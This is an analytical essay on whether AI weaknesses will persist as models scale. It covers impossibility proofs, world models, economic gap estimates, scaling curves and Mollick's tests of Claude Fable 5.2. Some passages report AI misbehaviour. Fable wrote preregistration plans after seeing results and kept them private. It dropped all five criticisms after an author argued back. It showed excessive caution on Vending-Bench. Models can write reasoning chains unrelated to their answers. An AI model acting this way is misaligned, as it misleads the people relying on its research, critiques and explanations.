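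This argument suggests that scaling may stop. A model with a thousand times more compute and data might not be weak, but perhaps nobody will be able to build one. To conclude that the remaining gaps will last, one must also assume that closing them takes more scaling than the available data and money allow. The argument then supports a practical version of the scale-only claim.

This argument doesn't easily apply to the step-by-step claim, because better algorithms are part of effective compute. If physical training compute stopped growing tomorrow but algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, effective compute would still grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. Growing by six orders of magnitude would then take between twelve and thirteen years, instead of the five in the earlier example. It might take longer, since some algorithmic gains depend on scale, as Gundlach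 and colleagues found. A shortage of inputs could therefore delay closing a gap by many years without making the gap permanent.

According to Smith, the panel says AI is already transforming fields that people had thought beyond its reach, including mathematics and software development. The panel expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the present pace continues.

### What the impossibility proofs prove

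In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim to prove mathematically that scaling can't remove certain failures, including hallucination and faulty reasoning. In their proofs, a hallucination is any wrong answer.

Their first theorem takes any list of models that a computer could generate, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, along with a list of all possible questions, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines a "correct" answer f to each question so that

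$$f(s_i) \neq h_i(s_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

If model 7 answers "yes" to question 7, for example, the correct answer under f is "no". So every model on the list, however large, gets at least one question wrong.

The reasoning is valid, but it relies on choosing the correct answers after seeing the models. It doesn't show that any model must be wrong about chemistry or French history, where the truth doesn't depend on what models answer. And f is computable, so some program that isn't on the list answers all of these questions correctly.

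According to a second theorem, each model can be made to fail infinitely often. The printed proof mistakenly pairs question k with model k mod (k + 1), which is always model k, so each model gets only one question designed to make it fail. Taking the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on fixes the proof, because each model then comes up infinitely many times. Even with this fix, the theorem is open to the same objection as the first.

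The third theorem deals with a real problem, the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could correct it with a table of the right answers for those programs. The model and the table together would then be an algorithm of the kind Turing proved impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

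But this holds only for a model that has to answer yes or no. A cautious system could run each program for a million steps, then answer "yes" if the program stops in that time and "I don't know" if it doesn't. It would never be wrong, but would leave infinitely many questions open. The theorem proves that every system must be ignorant of some things, not that it must make things up. Mohsin and colleagues describe a more ordinary reason for making things up, which is that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers can change that by scoring answers differently.

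Two further results concern finite information. The first is a counting argument. A thousand yes-or-no questions have 2^1000 possible answer keys, but there are fewer than 2^101 programs of at most 100 bits. Almost none of the answer keys can therefore be stored in so short a program, and a model of fixed size can't hold an unlimited number of unrelated facts. The other result is about how many training examples, n, a model needs to learn m unrelated yes-or-no facts with error at most ε and confidence 1 − δ:

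$$n = \Omega\left(\frac{m}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{m}{\delta}\right)$$

The Ω means "at least this many, up to a constant". This bound is too high because the proof presents a sufficient number of examples as the number required. If correct examples arrive at random, with every fact equally likely, about m ln(m/δ) of them are enough for a learner to see each fact once and memorise it, whatever ε is. But the less formal conclusion is right. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a learner has to come across it somewhere.

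The same limits seem to apply to people. Mohsin and colleagues write that hallucination is inevitable for any learning system in an open-ended domain, which would include a human being. Brains are finite, and no one knows a million strangers' birthdays. People can't settle the halting problem in general either. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one will never stop, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to establish that. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human insight goes beyond anything a computer can do. If he were right, the halting theorem could support even the any-AI claim, because it covers every computable system. Without a premise like his, these theorems don't show that AI systems are weaker than humans. People may be better at recognising what they don't know, but only experiments could show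 that.

One of the paper's results applies to transformers but not, as far as anyone knows, to brains. A transformer scores the tokens in its input and divides its attention among them according to the scores. If an input has one relevant token and N − 1 irrelevant ones, and the relevant token's lead in score stays the same, its share of attention falls towards zero as N grows. To keep its share constant, its lead has to grow in line with ln N. This growth is slow, so an input a thousand times longer requires a lead only about 6.9 points larger. The result is a difficulty for long inputs, but developers can work on it, and the paper lists remedies such as attending only to the highest-scoring tokens.

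The argument about reasoning is different again, because it isn't an impossibility proof at all. When a model writes out a chain of reasoning Z before giving an answer Y to a question X, the probability of the answer is

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{Z} P(Y \mid X, Z)\,P(Z \mid X)$$

Training that rewards only the final answer raises this sum regardless of which chains contribute to it. A model can therefore reach the right answer by a shortcut and write a chain that played no part in reaching it. Mohsin and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the chain had almost no effect on the answer in many tasks. This is a good reason to distrust a model's explanations, and perhaps its answers to unfamiliar problems. But it doesn't limit how often the answers can be right, and the paper's own remedy, rewarding correct steps as well, would be another incremental improvement.

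### What the critics are building

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models for industries such as manufacturing, robotics and biomedicine. He has given no definite date for the first model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* reports that the first phase is research and that commercial partners come later.

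The approach has already produced some results. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a model Meta built on LeCun's design, followed commands to move objects it hadn't seen before. The game-playing programs MuZero and Dreamer learn a model of how a game works and use it to plan, and Dupoux and colleagues credit such programs with superhuman play. These systems succeed at combining observation with action, but they are narrow. Transformer notes that planning with a learned world model is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks, and none of these systems approaches the range of a language model.

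System M exists only as a blueprint, as its inventors say. To find a good controller, they propose imitating evolution: an outer process selects among controllers, while in an inner process each agent learns during its simulated life. This would take millions of simulated lifetimes, as The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* explains, and simulators with realistic physics and social behaviour that run faster than real time. Judging by Cotra's evolution anchor, the search would need a lot of compute, although starting from today's networks would presumably take much less than starting from worms.

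The lack of a rival to language models is weak evidence against the critics so far, since AMI Labs is only about a year old and has far less money than the leading developers. A bigger difficulty for the critics is that world models may be combined with language models. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build large generative models that simulate the world. Techniques de l'Ingénieur observes that with AMI Labs the case for world models has shifted from replacing language models to complementing them. If the leading developers add a world model to a language model and the combination plans well, LeCun will have been right about what was missing, but the step-by-step claim will still have turned out false.

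### Predictions that failed

Defenders of scaling often reply that critics have made similar claims before. In January 2022, LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that when you push a table, an object resting on it moves too. He said that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released fourteen months later, answers such questions correctly.

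In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. He argued that scaling was not producing real comprehension and might already be running out, and that AI needed to combine neural networks with explicit symbol manipulation. GPT-4 came out a year later, followed by the reasoning models and the benchmark results described earlier.

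LeCun's mistake is the more damaging one because it concerned his premise. He underestimated how much a model can learn about the physical world from text. OpenAI's models may have seen his example by then, since the podcast was public, but they also handle variations on it.

The critics answer that they were talking about human-level intelligence, not useful products. The News International reports that LeCun told *Wired* that language models are becoming really good at generating code and will probably become more useful still, but that this won't lead to human-level intelligence. Marcus points out that models still make things up, as he said they would. He also argues that a model that solves problems by writing and running code is partly the hybrid he had asked for. His argument has some force, for the same reason that Byrnes doubts whether tools count as an efficiency gain. But Marcus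 is defending the claim that scale alone is not enough, and he concedes that developers found a way around that limit.

Optimists have a poor record too. In the late 1950s *The New York Times* described the perceptron, an early neural network, as the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The failed predictions of 2022 do show that sceptics were bad at naming the tasks that scaling would leave undone. LeCun now cites learning to drive with a few hours' practice instead of the object on the table. A model could pass the old test just by producing the right sentence, which isn't enough to pass the new one.

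## The case that gaps last but matter less

People who hold the third main view think AI will become far better than humans at most tasks but stay worse at a few, and they doubt that those few weaknesses will matter much. For example, an AI that needs far more practice than a teenager to learn to drive could still do most of the world's office work.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor at Wharton, has written about the unevenness of AI's abilities since 2023, when he and his co-authors called it the "jagged frontier". His December 2025 essay *The Shape of AI* compares two ways of drawing it. In Tomas Pueyo's picture, human ability stays roughly fixed while AI's abilities grow until it is better than people at everything, though still stronger in some areas than in others. In Colin Fraser's drawings, AI far surpasses people at some things and never catches up at others. Mollick thinks Fraser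 could be right, because language models don't permanently remember what they learn on a task, and that may be harder to fix than researchers expect.

The record so far fits parts of both views. The host of Sana Labs' interview *Ethan Mollick* remarks that models could win gold at mathematics olympiads before ChatGPT could reliably count the Rs in "strawberry". People don't learn these skills in that order, so AI does seem to have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people. But ChatGPT did learn to count the letters, as Pueyo would expect.

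### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Davidson explains the difference in shape by comparative advantage, the economists' term for being relatively better at some tasks than at others. AI does relatively well where training data is plentiful, tasks are short, answers are easier to check than to produce, and mistakes do little harm. Fixing a software bug usually has all four features: public examples are abundant, a fix takes minutes, running the tests shows whether it worked, and a failed attempt does almost no harm. Running a hospital has hardly any of these features. Humans may have large advantages of their own, since evolution and a lifetime of learning shaped the brain quite differently from the way training shapes AI.

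AI might therefore automate a good part of the economy long before it could automate the rest. Davidson's "effective FLOP gap" is the effective compute needed to train AGI divided by the amount needed to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. His best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

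He acknowledges that the evidence for the guess is thin. Language models look likely to master some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less training compute than others, and tasks across the economy vary more than benchmarks do, which suggests a larger gap. Comparisons with brains suggest a smaller one, because modest differences in brain size are associated with large differences in ability. But those comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale, so they ignore comparative advantage.

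At the 15-fold annual growth in the earlier example, even eight OOMs would take just under seven years. A weakness that survives a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute is a lasting gap by any reasonable definition, yet it might be gone in under four years. Davidson's framework assumes that no cognitive gap is permanent. It also allows for AI helping to increase effective compute. In his best-guess simulation, four OOMs take about twelve years without AI's help and about five with it.

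One critic of Davidson's model found an odd assumption in its code, which makes the easiest tasks easier to automate when the hardest tasks get harder. It is hard to see why the difficulty of running a hospital, for example, should make bookkeeping easier to automate. Suppose AGI needs 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, Davidson's median, and AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 10^32. If the hardest tasks turn out to need a thousand times more while the 20% figure stays the same, the code cuts the requirement for automating 5% of tasks by a factor of about twelve. Investors in the model respond to early automation, so their money arrives about two and a half years sooner.

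The same critic describes a future that the model leaves out, in which AI quickly automates the easy tasks but lacks good training data for the rest, and investors pull out. Progress would then be slow even if AGI didn't need an enormous amount of compute. One limitation Davidson himself lists is that the framework doesn't include data as an input.

Later work has not settled the size of the gap. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, AI begins to automate new tasks when 52% of the distance from the largest existing training run to AGI remains, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). If the whole distance is 11 OOMs, as in one of the model's worked examples, the gap is about 5.7 OOMs, or a factor of 500,000. This isn't an independent check, since *GATE* draws partly on Davidson.

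If effective compute has grown about tenfold a year since GPT-3 in 2020, as Astral Codex Ten calculated, the largest models are now near 10^30 FLOP, about two OOMs short of his 20% mark. Nobody has measured what share of cognitive tasks AI could readily perform today. If the share is already close to 20%, either AGI also needs less than 10^36 FLOP or the gap is wider than four OOMs, and an impressive model could be evidence for either.

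### Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026 Mollick published an account of Claude Fable 5.2, a new model from Anthropic. He defined AGI as an AI that matches most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer, which leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. By that standard he judged Fable "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI".

In one test, he asked Fable to make a game console out of a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions. Fable studied the keyboard's software to find out how the lights and the knob worked, then wrote six playable games on the first attempt.

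Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives about the park and water projects that local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick teaches entrepreneurship and would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped the test before the business opened, partly because he doubted that Fable could handle sales and marketing, so he never found out whether it could run the company.

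In a humanities test, Fable rebuilt the poet W. H. Auden's famously demanding 1941 literature course, which had 6,000 pages of reading. The result covered 35 major works and drew on Auden's published criticism. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game with bells to ring. Fable also explained the rhythm and wording of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but it hadn't found any of them itself.

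Mollick then asked for original research. Fable chose a question about the cost of registering a company and found public data to answer it. It estimated that registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about as much when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records showed no comparable change in business activity. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable. The paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly fixing the methods in advance, but it kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

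One person ran these tests on tasks he chose, and no experts attempted the same tasks for comparison. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the demonstration convincing but couldn't try it himself, because he couldn't afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes at a time.

Fable's benchmark results are also uneven. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review of the model, reports a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid remote work. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, Fable reached only 7.2%, up from 6.4% for the best earlier Claude model. It also did poorly on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Andon Labs, which runs that test, reported that Fable negotiated badly, paid 40% more for its stock and had trouble with memory. Fable also treated customer complaints and supplier failures as possible traps, so some of its excessive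 caution might not appear in a real shop. Still, the result gives some support to Mollick's doubt that a model with a good business plan could carry it out.

### How strengths offset weaknesses

The gaps Mollick found would matter less if AI could make up for them with strengths that people lack, most obviously speed and the ability to work in large numbers. *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, from June 2026, describes how Mollick asked the earlier Fable 5 for a map of travel times from various cities. It launched other AIs to help, and together they collected details of more than 2,200 flights. A team of 1,000 agents running the later Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

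An AI can also make up for carelessness by doing more work. *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research* compares two papers that Fable 5 wrote about higher education. It wrote the first from a single prompt and relied on secondary sources. For the second, it had feedback on the first and freedom to plan the project, and it ran more than 80 agents for nearly 15 hours and verified over 120 primary sources. By its own audit, it used nearly half of its 8 million tokens on checking. A careful scholar might need less checking, but couldn't do that much checking overnight.

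Wide knowledge can also help make up for weaker reasoning. An experienced doctor may reason more slowly than a young colleague but recognise a rare disease from a case twenty years ago. In the same way, a model that is poor at solving new problems can rely on having read about similar ones.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. If so, AI could come to contribute most of the world's research effort even while each copy has weaknesses.

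Copies of an AI system help much less when they all share the same weakness. On the Auden project, Fable used separate agents to criticise the text and check its facts. Mollick's own cross-checks found no major errors, but he still had to point out that the site was dull. On the research paper, more criticism made the writing worse.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises the same problem for economic models that measure research effort as a single quantity. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is no more plausible for copies of an AI at the students' level.

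People can supply some of what the copies lack. Mollick suspects that a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt at the newsletter business. He spent less than an hour on a paper he thinks would have taken a person months. But no human has fully checked that paper, and a full check could take far longer than he spent on the paper.

### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

The checking may then take up most of the time. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for computers that split up their work, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a fraction p of the job runs s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by

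$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 90 of them 100 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 hours and runs 9.2 times faster. Even with infinitely fast AI it would take 10 hours, so the speed-up can't exceed 10-fold. Halving the 10 remaining hours helps much more than speeding up the other 90 further. If AI could do 95 of the hours at the same 100-fold speed, the project would run nearly 17 times faster.

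Some slow parts reflect gaps in AI's abilities. In December 2025, Mollick wrote that language models read medical images poorly and are reluctant to push back, which he thought kept them from replacing doctors and therapists. Other slow parts have nothing to do with ability, such as clinical trials, where researchers have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results, however quickly someone found the drug. A human genius would have to wait too, so a slow trial doesn't show that AI is weaker than people, though it does limit what stronger AI can achieve.

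Defenders reply that Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same, whereas people reorganise work when part of it becomes much easier. A drug company could use the extra analysis to choose better candidates, so that fewer trials fail, even if each trial takes as long as before. A firm could also choose products that don't require the slow step. Or it could leave the slow step to people and move those who used to do the other 90% of the work onto it. In that case the same staff could still produce at most ten times as much as before, but that would be a very large gain.

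Tadepalli's model shows how much depends on reorganisation. Let L be the number of human researchers and α the share of research tasks that AI can do. With unlimited AI labour, the most research they could produce together is

$$\bar{R} = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If σ is close to zero, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, and automating 90% of them raises research effort at most tenfold, the same limit as in Amdahl's law. The limit is about 366 times at Tadepalli's value of 0.61, but only 27 times at 0.3. How much the remaining 10% of tasks matters therefore depends on σ, which is hard to measure. Even 366 times the research effort wouldn't produce 366 times the progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and new ideas get harder to find.

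### Which gaps would hold back what

AI research is probably easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Davidson assumes this in his model because AI research offers plenty of code to learn from and involves little physical work. Poor judgement about which experiments to run and what their results mean could still hold it back, and writing more code doesn't fix that. According to *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*, Anthropic's engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but this doesn't establish that they learn eight times as much from it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists hardware, data and theoretical insight as other bottlenecks that AI may be unable to relieve easily. Of these, only a lack of insight would clearly be a gap in ability.

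Tadepalli asks whether software progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips, and finds that missing AI abilities are less likely to be the limit than the supply of AI labour. Progress can keep accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the limit set by human-only tasks and the amount of AI labour that the chips can supply. He estimates that each doubling of effort produces 3.45 doublings of the limit (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 doublings of the labour supply (0.45 to 2.52). The labour supply was the tighter constraint in 80% of his simulations.

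This is useful evidence, but the model assumes that the human-only share keeps shrinking as AI improves. If even 2% of tasks stayed human-only and research couldn't be done without those tasks, the limit would stop rising and the acceleration would eventually end. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments use, so it can't show how much progress would slow while researchers wait for results.

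In the wider economy, physical work and dealing with people matter much more. So does the willingness of businesses to change how they work, which *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* treats as the main limit on AI's economic effects. Some gaps may last because they help sales. *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste*, an essay from November 2026, argues that good taste requires rejecting most things, which is bad for a product that has to please everyone. When the essayist showed the piece to Fable 5.2, the model found five flaws, then withdrew all five after he argued back. Such agreeableness could make a model useless as an editor or a therapist, but a developer could presumably sell a more stubborn model to customers who want one.

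If AI systems could not learn on the job, that would hold back both AI research and the wider economy, but probably the economy more. An AI company can train its next model on records of its own research, whereas a small manufacturer would need a model that could learn about its particular machines, customers and habits by working there.

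## What scaling curves can and cannot show

Whether AI's weakest abilities will catch up depends partly on whether they improve along with its strongest ones. If one underlying ability determines how well a model does everything, whatever makes it better at mathematics should also make it better at running a hospital, and gaps like those in Colin Fraser's drawings should eventually close. If models have many separate abilities, some could stay behind. Researchers have investigated this by checking how scores on different benchmarks correlate and how they change with training compute.

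### One ability or many

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, explains why. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that would account for the correlations between many tests. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports a stronger general factor in language models, accounting for 66% of the variation.

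Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on this pattern. It combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model m has one capability number, C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula for the expected score:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

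A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises from there.

A single number per model predicts its benchmark scores quite well, because benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

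Estimates of how much variation in benchmark scores a single factor explains differ considerably. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half for the data behind the ECI. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) at 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, gets 79% for twelve benchmarks, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gets 90% for five benchmarks and 19 models.

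Some of this agreement arises simply because the models were released at different times. Older children have bigger feet and larger vocabularies, so shoe size and vocabulary are correlated in any school, although neither causes the other. Models released years apart likewise differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI points out. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in models' positions on the main factor. Removing the effect of date cut that factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to about 60%, so the general factor is still strong but weaker than the headline figures suggest.

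Krakauer compared models within shorter periods. One component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. This might mean that abilities are becoming less correlated, but the second figure comes from only four models.

The variation that the general factor leaves out is partly systematic. In Epoch AI's data, the second component separates models good at working through computer tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant. Zhu examined the remaining variation by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the others. Three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one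 did, at least with the linear methods that worked best, even though the usual statistical rules supported keeping only one.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Anthropic's models are weak evidence for the contingent world, because the company's emphasis on coding agents didn't automatically make them exceptional at mathematics. The difference matters a lot for lasting gaps between AI systems and humans, because a skill that nobody trains would still improve in the deep world but not in the contingent one.

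### Correlation without parity

Even a perfect correlation between test scores wouldn't show that every skill will reach human level. Suppose five successive models score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% on a coding test, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% on a test of running a shop. The correlation between the tests is exactly 1, and one factor explains all the variation. But if people score 60% on the shop test, models improving by one point per generation would need another 55 generations to match them.

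Factor analysis can't detect this because researchers usually standardise the scores first, subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. This makes the two sets of scores in the example identical. The calculation doesn't use the human score. A test on which every model scores zero has no spread to divide by, so the analysis has to leave it out, even though it may reveal the largest gap.

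Epoch AI warns against using its separate indices for mathematics and software engineering to compare progress between fields, because its method scales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 is doing better at mathematics than its other results would predict. These scores don't show whether AI as a whole is catching up with people faster in mathematics than in other fields.

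*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval, so a steady rise on the index doesn't mean that AI is approaching human ability at a steady rate.

### Two curves that look the same

A more direct approach is to plot one benchmark's scores against training compute and see whether the curve levels off. Scores usually rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, which gives an S shape when the compute axis is logarithmic. A common formula is

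$$s(x) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta x)}}$$

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the score of a model with no skill, and L is the most that scores can rise above y₀. The constants a and β set where the rise happens and how steep it is. The ceiling, y₀ + L, is the test-score counterpart of the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula. If the ceiling is below the human score, the gap will remain no matter how much compute developers add to the same method.

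So an accurate estimate of the ceiling would settle the scale-only claim for that task. The trouble is that early data hardly constrain it. Consider two curves that both start from zero:

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{27 - x}} \qquad\qquad B(x) = \frac{0.5}{1 + e^{26.3 - x}}$$

Curve A rises towards 100% and curve B towards 50%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
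| 10^23 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 10^24 | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 10^25 | 12% | 11% |
| 10^27 | 50% | 33% |
| 10^30 | 95% | 49% |

If people score 80%, AI on curve A passes them at about 10^28.4 FLOP, while AI on curve B never does. Nobody could tell the two curves apart using only the scores of models trained with up to 10^24 FLOP. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score of 4.7% by about 0.7 percentage points, and the curves differ by less than 0.2 points at that score.

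The match occurs because, far below its midpoint, a curve of this kind is almost a pure exponential, L × e^(x − m), where L is the ceiling and m is the midpoint. Halving the ceiling and moving the midpoint 0.7 to the left nearly cancel out, because e^0.7 is about 2. Early scores show how fast ability is growing, but many combinations of ceiling and midpoint give nearly the same early growth.

Data from further up the curve can also mislead, because a fitted ceiling often reflects only the best models in the sample. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) fitted such a curve to MMLU scores and set the ceiling at 80%, since no model in its data had scored higher. Krakauer fitted curves to the best scores over time instead of against compute, using seven to ten points for each, and his ceiling for the same test is 94%. His ceiling for HumanEval, a coding test,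 is 104%, which is impossible. His ceiling for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is 92%, and models have since scored about 95%.

### Prescriptive Scaling

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used far more data in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* to study what score a developer can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute, once the model has also had the usual later training. They used about 5,000 public leaderboard results for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and tested another 2,400 models themselves. The models date from 2022 to March 2026.

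Models with the same pre-training compute can have very different scores because developers train them differently afterwards. The researchers therefore fitted S-shaped curves to the 98th percentile instead of the average, so that only 2% of models at each level of compute should score above the curve. To test whether the curves held over time, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and checked it against models from the next period.

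Four of the six benchmarks had stable curves: GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks) and MUSR (reasoning problems in the form of long stories). For these four, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The curve for following instructions moved somewhat at first, and the curve for MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics, kept rising.

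A stable curve means that the best score for a given amount of compute hardly changed over time. At 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, the estimated limits were 42% on GPQA, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5. These limits apply only to that amount of compute, and a model with a hundred times more could still score higher.

Mathematics behaved differently mainly because post-training raises math scores so much. Models that had only been pre-trained were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, which depends largely on knowledge, but far below it on MATH Level 5. Presumably a model has to learn most of its facts during pre-training, whereas developers can teach it to work through problems later, especially when a program can check the answers.

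In a separate analysis by model size, the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Most of the improvement in mathematics came at the high-compute end. This is consistent with the large gain at 13 billion parameters, because a fairly small model can still use a lot of compute. Training 13 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

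A ceiling for mathematics estimated from the early models would have been badly wrong because the methods changed, not because of the size of the sample. The four stable benchmarks give sceptics better evidence, since new methods did little to raise scores on them at a fixed level of compute. I'd still be careful with that result. An error of two percentage points could mean that 4% of new models were above the line instead of 2%, which is twice as many. Many models on the leaderboards are also older base models with new training on top, so improvements in pre-training would be slow to show up. But the stable curves also held up fairly well for the models the researchers tested themselves, some of which were a year newer.

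Zhang and colleagues also ran the kind of factor analysis described above. Three components explained about 95% of the variation in scores, but only the largest rose clearly with pre-training compute. If this holds more widely, a skill that depends mostly on the smaller components won't improve much just because developers pre-train bigger models. Improving it would require other changes, such as different data or different later training.

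### Flat lines in small models

Some skills don't appear to improve with scale. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) tested two families of open models, OPT and Pythia, with between 70 million and 30 billion parameters. The models had to answer 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, solve 250 arithmetic problems and decide whether the two questions in each of 250 pairs had the same meaning.

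As the OPT models grew, their arithmetic scores rose from 2.4% to 31%, but their scores for recognising paraphrases stayed at around 60%. On the MMLU questions, they scored 19 to 20% at every size, though their loss there fell smoothly from 3.1 to 2.1. Marín calls such results capability ceilings. The MMLU results show that loss can keep falling as models grow without any visible gain in skill.

The MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give 25% on average. A model that always chose the same letter could easily score 20% on a sample of 250 questions, because the correct answers may not be evenly split among the letters. The models were probably not solving the problems at any size, which puts them on the flat bottom of the S-curve. At that point, we can't tell from their scores whether the skill will appear with a hundred times more compute or never appear.

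The paper also reports a separate experiment on the models' attention, in which two of the OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU questions before Marín changed anything. He doesn't explain why these scores differ from 20%. All the MMLU scores in that experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so the sample was probably tiny.

Marín ran the tests in January 2024 on models that were already old, and he writes that they show failures of specific implementations, not of the whole approach. That seems right, because Chinchilla's MMLU result had already shown in 2022 that a bigger and better-trained model of the same general kind could do well on the test as a whole. Results from a small open model can show that an ability is missing at that scale and with that training. They can support a claim about the leading models only if the score has risen above its minimum and then levelled off, or if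 there is some independent reason to think that scale can't help.

Experiments on small models may also show no trend simply because nobody tuned the models properly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, but they could see one with 64, and it was accurate with 256. Poor tuning can't fully explain Marín's flat line, because his models' loss did fall smoothly.

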